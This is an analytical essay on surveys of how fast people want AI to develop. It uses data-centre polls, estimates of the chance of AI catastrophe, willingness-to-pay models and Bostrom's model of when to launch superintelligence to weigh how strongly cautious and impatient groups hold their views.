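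Wary opinions can be recent too. Strong opposition to local data centres rose by 13 points in about four months among largely the same people. Within a single Echelon Insights survey, strong opposition to an AI data centre fell from 44% to 39% after respondents judged six claims about the harm data centres do and six arguments in their favour.

### Separating data centres from AI

The most lopsided ratios come from questions about a data centre near the respondent's home, which people may oppose for reasons that have little to do with the pace of AI. In the TrueDot survey, 23% said their main worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, while 15% named harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about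 AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

Opposition to data centres grows as the proposed location gets closer to home. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A data centre speeds up AI by the same amount wherever it stands, so the extra opposition of roughly 25 points can't be about speed. Some people who want AI development to continue also don't want to live near a data centre. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which supporters of Trump's MAGA movement preferred continued development of advanced AI to a pause by 55% to 27%, but opposed a data centre within ten miles of home by 40% to 29%.

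Echelon Insights asked about eight kinds of building, so its results can show how much of the strength of opinion is specific to AI. The table shows the share of each side that answered "strongly".

| Building in the respondent's community | Opponents who were strongly opposed | Supporters who were strongly in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre for AI | 71% | 33% |
| Data centre for digital services | 64% | 31% |
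| Nuclear power plant | 67% | 41% |
| Chip factory | 49% | 37% |
| Amazon distribution centre | 50% | 38% |
| Solar farm | 62% | 53% |
| Wind farm | 57% | 52% |
| Traditional factory | 42% | 43% |

Opponents held their views more strongly than supporters did on every project except the traditional factory, even on solar and wind farms, which most people wanted. Some of the strong feeling about data centres is therefore a general reaction to being asked about nearby construction. The purpose of the building also matters, since describing a data centre as being for AI rather than for searches and video streaming raised strong opposition from 34% to 44% of voters. But opponents of the search and streaming version were already about twice as likely as its supporters to answer "strongly", so AI accounts for only a small part of the difference in firmness.

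The difference is much smaller on questions that aren't about data centres. When Verasight asked about the pace of AI, 51% of the slow side and 40% of the fast side felt strongly. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who expected AI to affect the country negatively said "very negative", while 44% of those who expected a positive effect said "very positive". Echelon Insights asked about a law to keep people under 16 from using AI, and half of its supporters and 44% of its opponents felt strongly. Either of the last two differences could be chance on its own. Together with Verasight's, they suggest that the cautious side holds its views on AI somewhat more strongly, by perhaps ten points, compared with 38 points over an AI data centre.

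### What a "strongly" is worth

Respondents give up nothing by answering "strongly", and the word doesn't mean the same amount to everyone. One person who chooses it may value the outcome at $50 and another at $5,000. The ratio between the two sides still indicates how much more the smaller side would have to care, per person, to balance the larger. In Verasight's survey there were 2.5 people at the slow end of the scale for each person at the fast end, so the fast end would outweigh the slow end if people there cared more than 2.5 times as much on average. On local data centres in summer 2026, strong supporters would have had to care almost nine times as much as strong opponents to balance them.

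Strong answers are also weaker evidence of the skew than they seem. On Verasight's scale the median answer was 4, which is neutral, and the mean was 4.6, which is further towards slowing AI down. If each step on the scale represented the same amount of money, that would be a pro-caution skew. Annenberg's question on data centres shows how easily such a result can reverse. With "strongly oppose" scored as −2 and "strongly support" as +2, the median in spring was 0 and the mean was −0.50. In summer the mean fell to −0.86, but the median dropped a whole step to −1, so the mean went from below the median to above it even though the public had become more hostile.

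The scale also has a ceiling. Someone who would sell their house to delay AI gives the same answer as someone who would only sign a petition, and the same is true among people who want to speed AI up. These polls can't show how many people on either side would make that large a sacrifice.

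## How much would people who fear catastrophe pay for delay?

Graded poll answers can't show how much people would give up for a slower pace, but the amount can be estimated for those who fear that AI will kill them. Economists have studied what people pay to reduce other risks of death, and several surveys have asked how likely an AI catastrophe is. Multiplying the two often gives more than $100,000 per person. The main doubts are whether people would act on the probabilities they state and whether a delay would make them any safer.

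### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Estimates of p(doom) usually have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean well above the median. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%.

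People who work on AI safety give higher numbers with a similar skew. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. Many of them chose their careers because they already thought the risk was high, so the attendees' answers don't represent AI experts in general.

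Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults a similar question in June 2023. From their answers, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that the median American would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, and that the mean would be 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people saw no chance.

| Group | Date | Respondents | Median | Mean |
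|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| US adults | June 2023 | 2,407 | 15% | 26% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 51% |
| Harvard audience, after the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 60–80% | 57% |

The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin and Soares surveyed it before and after the event. Its estimates don't show the upward skew. Answers can't exceed 100%, so when the median is above 50%, a few optimists can lower the mean more than a few pessimists can raise it. The audience was also self-selected. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates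 in 2024. The question probably raised the estimates too, because it told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

Forecasters with good track records are far less worried. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests) tried to change each other's minds about such risks. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among 29 AI experts, and 2% in a separate public sample. Individual superforecasters' nonzero estimates differed by a factor of up to 100 billion. With estimates so far apart, the mean depends almost entirely on the few highest.

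The institute's newer panel also includes members of the public, but its recent questions have covered timing and smaller disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median member of the public expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. People who expect AI to progress slowly have less reason to fear that it will kill them personally.

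More recent polls have mostly had people rate the risk in words instead of percentages. In mid-September 2026, the polling firm Public First asked Americans about the risk of AI destroying humanity. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 17% thought that outcome was almost certain, 46% called the risk large or moderate, 15% called it small, and 7% saw none. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) similarly reports that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

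### From a probability to a sum of money

Suppose that 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of death by one in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). It describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that US agencies use a VSL of about $10 million or more when they set safety rules. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

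A delay rarely removes the whole risk, so the calculation needs one more number:

WTP for delay ≈ p(doom) × share of the risk that the delay removes × VSL

If a year's delay removes a tenth of the risk, it reduces the chance of dying by half a percentage point for a person with a p(doom) of 5%, which is worth $50,000. For a person with a p(doom) of 50%, the reduction is five percentage points, worth $500,000. These amounts are proportional to the share of the risk that a year's delay would remove, which nobody knows.

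| p(doom) | Who gives this answer | Delay removes a tenth of the risk | Delay removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster | $3,800 | $380 |
| 5% | Median AI researcher | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 15% | Median US adult | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| 25% | Median leader in AI safety | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| 50% | Typical Harvard attendee before the talk | $500,000 | $50,000 |

The rule multiplies p(doom) by a fixed dollar amount, so WTP has the same skew as p(doom). US adults have a median p(doom) of 15% and a mean of 26%, so their mean WTP for such a delay would be $260,000, or $110,000 more than the median. Paying for delay counts as a negative value of speed, so fear alone would produce a skew toward caution.

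The rule applies only to catastrophes that would kill the person paying. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. But people would pay little to avoid a disaster at the smaller end of that range, since 50 deaths, valued at $10 million each, come to about $1.50 per American. Large fear-driven willingness to pay comes almost entirely from people who take extinction or near-extinction seriously.

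Other adjustments are less drastic. Several people in the summit survey pointed out that humanity could lose control of its future without dying, and one put the chance of extinction below 10%. The VSL doesn't measure the value of avoiding disempowerment. A risk decades away also threatens fewer of a person's remaining years. For a 40-year-old and a risk ten years off, Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. In the other direction, many people would pay to protect their children as well as themselves. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even on an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that doesn't rely on the interests of people in the far future.

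### Why the rule fails for large risks

Under the rule, someone with a p(doom) of 50% would value removing the risk completely at $5 million, which few people have. The VSL comes from small risks, where a payment hardly changes how a person lives. Multiplying it by a large risk ignores how painful it would be to give up one's last dollars.

A better calculation needs an assumption about how well-being depends on consumption. Economists often start with log utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an American with 40 years left to live and about $40,000 a year to spend, or $1.6 million in total. A VSL of $10 million is 6.25 times that amount. Let p be the person's p(doom), d the number of percentage points that the delay removes, and s the largest share of lifetime consumption they would give up. They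 are indifferent when

(1 − p + d) × (6.25 + ln(1 − s)) = (1 − p) × 6.25

The left side is the chance of surviving with the delay, times the value of a life with less to spend. The right side is the same product without the delay. Solving for s gives

s = 1 − exp(−6.25d / (1 − p + d))

| p(doom) | Points of risk removed | Simple rule | With log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | $50,000 | $52,000 |
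| 50% | 5 | $500,000 | $690,000 |
| 10% | 10 | $1,000,000 | $740,000 |
| 50% | 50 | $5,000,000 | $1,530,000 |

The simple rule is accurate for small risks, but its estimate is far too high when the delay removes a large one. In the second row, however, its estimate is too low, because someone who thinks they have a 50% chance of dying gives up less by spending money they may not live to use.

These amounts still assume that people can hand over income they have not yet earned. No bank would lend someone $690,000 to pay for a slower AI industry, so most people's real limit is their savings plus whatever they can borrow. A limit of that kind can reverse the skew. Take five people whose estimates of p(doom) match the median and mean among US adults, and suppose that a year's delay removes a tenth of the risk:

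| p(doom) | WTP without a limit | WTP with a limit of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 15% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 30% | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| 79% | $790,000 | $200,000 |
| Mean | $260,000 | $122,000 |

The median is $150,000 in both columns. Without a limit, the mean WTP for delay is well above the median, so the skew is pro-caution. With the limit, the two most frightened people can't pay much more than the person in the middle, so the mean falls below the median and the skew becomes pro-speed. If the delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, nobody would reach the limit and the skew would be pro-caution again. Real limits also vary widely. A multimillionaire with a p(doom) of 79% could pay the full $790,000, so a dollar-weighted mean depends on whether the frightened people are rich.

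Wealth matters even for people far from their limit, because those who live better have more to lose. In one version of Jones's model, a person who consumes twice as much as the average American would pay more than four times as much to avoid the same small risk. He concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI.

Willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take as compensation for a change they don't want, has no such limit. Someone with no savings and a p(doom) of 50% can pay almost nothing for a delay, and so looks nearly indifferent when measured by WTP, but might refuse a million dollars to let AI arrive a year sooner.

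### How much a whole society should pay

In his 2025 paper, Jones asks what share of national income is worth spending to reduce a one-time extinction risk about ten years away. His condition for the best share, s, is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly 2% of its GDP. Under his main assumptions (a 1% risk, half of which money could remove), the best share is 15.8% a year.

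The amount grows more slowly than the risk. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best share of GDP to spend only from 15.8% to 23.2%. Jones's straight-line approximation would give 40% instead of 15.8%, but he says it is not valid for spending that large. The result depends just as much on how much of the risk spending can remove. If only a fifth is removable, the share falls to 5.9%. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or the spending did too little.

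Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much larger numbers. They imagine a benevolent planner who can pay to turn a risky AI into a perfectly safe one, and they ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever. For a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the answer with log utility is at least 69% in every case they consider and 87.5% in their main one. Their equations reduce to a short formula:

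share = 1 − exp(−p × (v + g/r))

Here p is the risk, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate once AI arrives, and r is the discount rate. The term g/r represents the boom that extinction would prevent. In the main case g is 30% and r is 3%, so g/r is 10.

The value of life, v, also has a large effect, and theirs is unusually high. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes v about 10.8. Jones uses 6, from the VSL. Using 6 in the formula lowers the 87.5% to 80% and the lowest figure from 69% to 50%. Those are still huge amounts, but they describe a planner buying complete safety in an economy growing by 30% a year, who is in a very different position from a person with a mortgage who is offered a single year's delay.

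Growiec and Prettner also consider how much risk would be worth taking to get AI at all, as Jones did in his 2023 paper. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. The coefficient is 1 for log utility, and at values above 1, even unlimited wealth can improve life only up to a ceiling. Jones finds that if AI raised growth to 10% a year, a one-time extinction risk of up to 35% would be acceptable at a coefficient of about 1, but only 4.9% at 2 and 1.9% at 3.

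Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5 and conclude that society should accept AI only if p(doom) is below 0.28%. The median estimate in nearly every group surveyed is higher, which would make the case for stopping overwhelming. But at that coefficient, their scale for consumption makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. Using Jones's value of 6 years instead raises the acceptable risk to about 16%, which is well above AI researchers' median of 5% but below the safety leaders' 25%.

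### Would a delay reduce the risk?

People with a high p(doom) have good reason to make sacrifices for a delay if they think humanity would use the time to make AI safer. AI safety researchers seem to think so. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that safety researchers mostly wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon". Experts who thought people exaggerate the catastrophic risks tended to want it earlier. Only about one in ten people responded to the survey, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, but the pattern fits the rule.

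For someone who thinks doom is 90% likely whenever AI arrives, a delay removes none of the risk, so the rule gives a WTP of zero. That is too low, because a later catastrophe would still leave them an extra year of life. At the $250,000 that Jones assigns to a year, a 90% chance of gaining one is worth $225,000, ignoring what they would lose by waiting in the other 10% of cases. Other pessimists might pay to avoid a delay, because a pause could raise the risk if careful companies stopped while reckless ones carried on. Growiec and Prettner warn that coordination within the US would fail if China and others did not join in.

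Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do, so two people who agree on p(doom) can still disagree about whether to wait. Suppose that AI would raise annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, and that waiting a year would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. On Growiec and Prettner's assumptions with log utility, the lost growth slightly outweighs the gain in safety. With a risk aversion of 2 and Jones's value of life, the same delay is worth about two years of consumption, or roughly $80,000, because a ceiling on well-being makes the lost growth matter much less.

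Jones leaves out the option of waiting but says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a follow-up to his paper, adds the option of pausing to work on safety. It also allows for some economic growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

Longer life would change the comparison more than faster growth would. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, the risk that Jones finds acceptable at a risk aversion of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%, which is above the safety leaders' median p(doom). Even someone quite afraid of AI might then want it soon, particularly if they expect to die before a delayed AI could help them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off.

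### Do people believe their own numbers?

The calculation assumes that the probabilities people state are beliefs they act on, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A question's wording can change the answer far more than any plausible change in opinion would. In research for the Persuasion Tournament, members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 from all causes. The median was 5% in a group that answered with a percentage, and one in 30 million in a group that answered with odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. If a delay removed a tenth of the risk, the rule would value it at $50,000 using the first median and about three cents using the second.

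A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled that the size of this effect surprised the team. The employee thought it probably mattered less for the experts, who had mostly formed their views beforehand, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but a population's mean willingness to pay depends mostly on people in neither group.

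People also tend to choose round numbers. Growiec and Prettner list nine estimates of p(doom), eight of them from well-known figures in AI, such as 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and 70% from Daniel Kokotajlo. All nine are round numbers or ranges between round numbers, except the superforecasters' 0.38%. Someone who answers 50% may mean that they have no idea. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* makes a similar point about people at AI companies, who can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people outside would never board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

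The estimates aren't very stable either. An event at Harvard that lasted about an hour raised the mean estimate from 50.5% to 56.9%. By the rule, that increase made a year's delay worth $64,000 more to the average attendee. People who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

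Some fear of extinction may reflect political attitudes as much as estimates of the risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Both groups had seen the same advances in AI. Liberals may have changed their minds about the danger, or about the companies and politicians who want AI to move fast.

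The most serious problem is that people seem to worry little about a danger they call likely. In the survey that Elsey and Moss analysed, respondents put the chance of extinction at 26% on average, yet 68% of US adults worried at most a little about AI's effects in their daily lives. In The Argument's poll, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. People who really expected a one-in-four chance of dying would presumably rank it above the price of groceries. People also seem more troubled by other harms from AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but many more were worried about people using AI to harm others.

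Covid-19 gives a rough idea of how far behaviour can fall short of the rule. Jones puts the mortality risk at about 0.3%, which would justify paying $30,000 per person to avoid it. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, or about $3,400 each at today's incomes. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of those who died were old and had fewer years to lose, and because lost output isn't the most that people would have paid. In an earlier model, Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated that maximum at 28% of a year's GDP. Still, Covid was already killing people, while an AI catastrophe is so far only a forecast.

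It is hard to believe that most people who state a high p(doom) would pay $100,000 or more for delay. It is more plausible for the small group who both expect a catastrophe and treat it as a priority. Political donations by safety advocates are better evidence of what this group would pay than any survey. Even a group that small could raise the mean. If 2% of voters would each pay $50,000 for a year's delay, they would add $1,000 to the mean across all voters and leave the median almost unchanged.

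## Do people with little time left to live want AI sooner?

Delay also leads to deaths, because people keep dying of other causes while they wait. Someone with a year to live who hopes AI will lead to a cure gains nothing from a system that arrives in three years. People in that position should be among those who value speed most, and if preferences are weighted by intensity, one of them could in theory outweigh many other people. American polls show little sign of this, since older people are about as likely as younger people, or more likely, to think AI is moving too fast. But most older people aren't dying, and pollsters don't seem to have asked terminally ill people about the pace of AI.

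### Bostrom's case for haste

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. The patient may die during surgery, but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

His simplest model is a go/no-go test. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose that superintelligence either kills everyone at once or improves medicine so much that people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good. That rate is about 0.07% a year, so they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the risk that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy when

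(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The test hardly distinguishes the old from the young when the prize is 1,400 years of life. A patient with two years left could accept a 99.9% risk, and a child with 80 years left could accept a 94% risk. If the prize is 20 extra years, the patient could still accept a 91% risk, but the child could accept only 20%.

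A choice between launching now and never launching is artificial, so Bostrom next models how long to wait. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. But if a 50% risk falls by only a hundredth each year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too slowly.

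These results depend on how people value distant years. The eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years if people discount each further year of life by 3%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to zero. Adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 1.1 years.

Someone who accepts this reasoning may want both faster development and a pause, a preference that a poll question about whether AI is moving too fast can't capture. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test, so he often favours finishing it quickly and then waiting some months or a few years before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, where the technology would be ready in five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now if the risk starts at 20% and eight years from now if it starts at 80%.

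Bostrom recognises that the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. Other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want it sooner than those who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and may not survive a long wait.

### How much the best date differs between people

A simplified version of the timing model gives a sense of the differences. Suppose that a person cares only about living to see a successful launch. If the launch takes place t years from now, their chance of doing so is

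exp(−mt) × (1 − P × exp(−rt))

Here, m is the person's mortality hazard, their probability of dying in a given year. P is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The first factor is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well.

Waiting pays as long as the safety gained outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime. The two balance when the remaining risk has fallen to m/(m + r). A person who faces less risk than that today should want no delay. For anyone else, the best wait is

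t = (1/r) × ln(P(m + r)/m)

The table uses a starting risk of 30% and a yearly rate of safety progress of 10%. (The rates are continuous, so a mortality hazard of 50% leaves 61% of people alive after a year.)

| Person | Mortality hazard | Waiting should end when the risk is | Best wait | Chance of seeing a successful launch today | Chance if the launch is a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
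| Terminally ill patient | 50% | 83% | None | 70% | 44% |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 20% | 4 years | 70% | 71% |
| Young adult | 0.1% | 1% | 34 years | 70% | 73% |

The last two columns matter most for the intensity skew. A year's delay leaves the patient 26 percentage points worse off, the average person one point better off, and the young adult about three points better off. If every point counted equally, one patient's loss would offset the gains of about 24 average people or nine young adults, but in a vote on the delay, any two of them would outvote the patient.

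Bostrom's own formula, in an appendix to his paper, also counts the years that people live before the launch and the deaths that still occur after it:

t = (1/r) × ln(P(m + r)/(m − m₁))

where m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, or 1/1,400. With the same inputs it gives no wait for the patient, 4.3 years for the average person and 46.6 years for the young adult. The simplification is therefore harmless except for the young, whose risk of dying is already so close to m₁ that they gain little from haste.

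A bigger flaw is that both formulas keep each person's hazard constant. A young adult whose hazard stayed at 0.1% a year could expect to live another 1,000 years without AI. In reality, the American death rate is about 1.6% a year at age 65 and rises by roughly 9% with each year of age. With hazards rising this way, the simplified model's best wait is about 25 years for a 20-year-old, four and a half years for a 65-year-old, and zero from age 76 onward.

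That age depends heavily on p(doom). A person should want no delay if their mortality hazard is above Pr/(1 − P), which gives these cut-offs when r is 10%:

| p(doom) | Hazard above which no delay is best | Age at which Americans reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 53 |
| 15% | 1.8% | 66 |
| 30% | 4.3% | 76 |
| 50% | 10% | 85 |

If p(doom) is 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers, a large part of the adult population would do best with no delay. At 15%, the median American's estimate, the people who would do best with no delay would mostly be pensioners.

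### Mortality alone produces a pro-speed skew

Bostrom's average hazard of 2.5% is too high for short waits. Across the world's population it would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times his own figure of 170,000. The reason is that most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die soon. (The error shrinks over longer waits, as the people alive today grow old.)

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76% of the world's people die each year. The median person is a little over 30 and has a hazard of perhaps 0.2%. The mean is so much higher because a small number of old and sick people face most of the risk. Those two hazards are enough to work out what a year's delay does to the median person's chance of seeing a successful launch, and to the average chance across everyone alive:

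| Starting risk | Median person | Average across everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +2.7 points | +2.3 points |
| 5% | +0.3 points | −0.2 points |

At both levels of risk, the average is less favourable to delay than the median, so differences in mortality create a pro-speed skew. At 30% risk, the population as a whole still gains from the delay. At 5% risk, the median person gains slightly but the population as a whole loses, so a majority could vote for a delay that shortens more lives than it saves. If people's preferences followed their chances of survival, this would be an example of the intense-minority problem.

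The model simplifies a lot by assuming that a successful launch saves everyone immediately, that people want the extra centuries, and that they don't care what happens to anyone else. It also treats death as the worst outcome, although some people fear that AI could leave them alive and powerless.

### What older Americans say

The share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast rose with age in YouGov's first May poll, from 64% of adults under 30 to 79% of those aged 65 and over. If people's views followed the model, this share would fall with age. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes the same rise among registered voters in January. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found a smaller age difference on a similar question, with 28% of adults under 45 content with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults.

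In February, Pew Research Center found almost no difference by age, with 61% to 65% of every age group saying "too quickly". This finding deserves more weight than YouGov's 15-point gap because Pew used a random sample. But Pew also offered a "not sure" option, and its *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) reports that older adults were more unsure about what AI will do over the next 20 years. If they were also more unsure about the pace, "not sure" answers would hide some of their unease. None of the four polls shows older people asking for faster development.

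This is a poor test of what dying people want, though. Only about 4% of Americans aged 65 and over die in a given year. In a sample of 5,000 adults, perhaps 45 will die within the year, and some of them don't know it. Even if all of them wanted AI sooner, they would hardly affect the results for their age group. About 2% of people in Pew's and YouGov's polls said AI was moving too slowly, which is roughly the share of Americans who will die within two years. These could be largely the same people or unrelated groups. A better test would compare sick and healthy people of the same age.

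### Why age might not make people impatient

Bostrom anticipated that people's stated preferences might not match his model for several reasons, one being that groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards. The evidence for this is mixed. YouGov found that 33% of adults under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 19% of those aged 45 to 64. Younger adults were also more likely to expect economic gains for everyone. That would help explain why fewer of them object to the pace. But Pew Research Center found young adults more sceptical than their elders about AI's future impact, so it isn't clear that older people are more pessimistic.

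Older people may also favor delay for the sake of their grandchildren. With a starting risk of 30%, a 78-year-old loses less than one percentage point from a year's delay, while a young grandchild gains almost three. A grandparent who cares equally about both should want the delay. A terminally ill grandparent, who loses 26 points, would need about ten grandchildren to want it. Bostrom thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. He may be right at a risk of 5%, where parents over 53 lose from waiting. At 30%, it doesn't cancel out, because parents younger than 76 also gain from a short delay and concern for them is no reason to hurry.

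People might also be embarrassed to say they would risk everyone's lives to save their own. Embarrassment probably explains little, because most respondents to these polls answer online, without an interviewer.

A more likely explanation seems to be that when a pollster mentions AI, most people think about chatbots, jobs, scams and electricity bills rather than their own death. Many people are hopeful about AI in medical research, but someone can believe it will help cure diseases without expecting it to cure their own.

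### Would the cures come in time?

Even patients who have high hopes for AI may doubt that it will help them, because researchers have to test a new treatment, regulators have to approve it and companies have to produce enough of it. Bostrom doesn't expect AI slightly short of superintelligence to reduce death rates quickly, because of clinical trials and the time that treatments take to spread around the world. But in his models, everyone's death rate falls on the day superintelligence is launched.

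Suppose instead that treatments reach patients five years after a successful launch. The terminally ill patient in the example then has a 5.7% chance of living to receive one if the launch is today, and a 3.6% chance if it is a year later. The year's delay lowers their chance by about two percentage points instead of 26, so someone with six months left has almost no reason to care whether superintelligence arrives in 2029 or 2030. For the average person, a five-year lag makes little difference. The people who would gain most from an earlier launch are therefore also those whose gain depends most on how quickly treatments follow.

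This suggests that the strongest demand for speed may come from people who expect to live another five or ten years, rather than from those who are about to die. That is long enough for faster AI development to matter to them, but short enough for a delay to be frightening. This group might include patients with slowly progressing diseases, such as Parkinson's or some cancers, and many healthy people in their seventies.

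### What dying people would pay for a chance

Research on end-of-life care gives reasons to expect that people who do see a chance would pay a lot for it. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996), the economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser described the "dead-anyway" effect. Money is of little use to someone who will probably die before spending it. If a patient has a 10% chance of surviving, a dollar is worth about a tenth as much to them, on average, as to someone who is sure to live, so they should pay about ten times as much for each percentage point of survival if the sums are small compared with their wealth. Larger payments hurt more, because a patient who survived would be left poor. People who want to leave money to their families should also pay less.

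Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Tomas Philipson used similar reasoning in *The Value of Life Near Its End and Terminal Care* (2007) to explain why people spend so much on treatments that add only weeks or months. They also argued that hope itself has value. A patient who stays alive a little longer might live to see a better treatment, and may enjoy the remaining time more because of that hope.

In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope* (2012), Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues asked people with cancer to choose between two treatments with similar average survival, one a safe bet and the other offering a small chance of living much longer. Seventy-seven percent chose the gamble. Faster AI would be a similar gamble for a dying patient, so the patients' choices suggest that the moderate dislike of risk Bostrom assumes may be wrong for the people his argument is about. However, the cancer patients were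 risking only their own lives, and faster AI could endanger other people too.

Very old patients appear more protective of the time they have left. Bostrom cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over said how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. People who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance, and patients still alive a year later were even less willing to trade. Bostrom takes this as evidence that life keeps its value in old age and that old people would therefore want more of it. The result could equally mean that they would refuse an AI launch with a 30% chance of killing them tomorrow.

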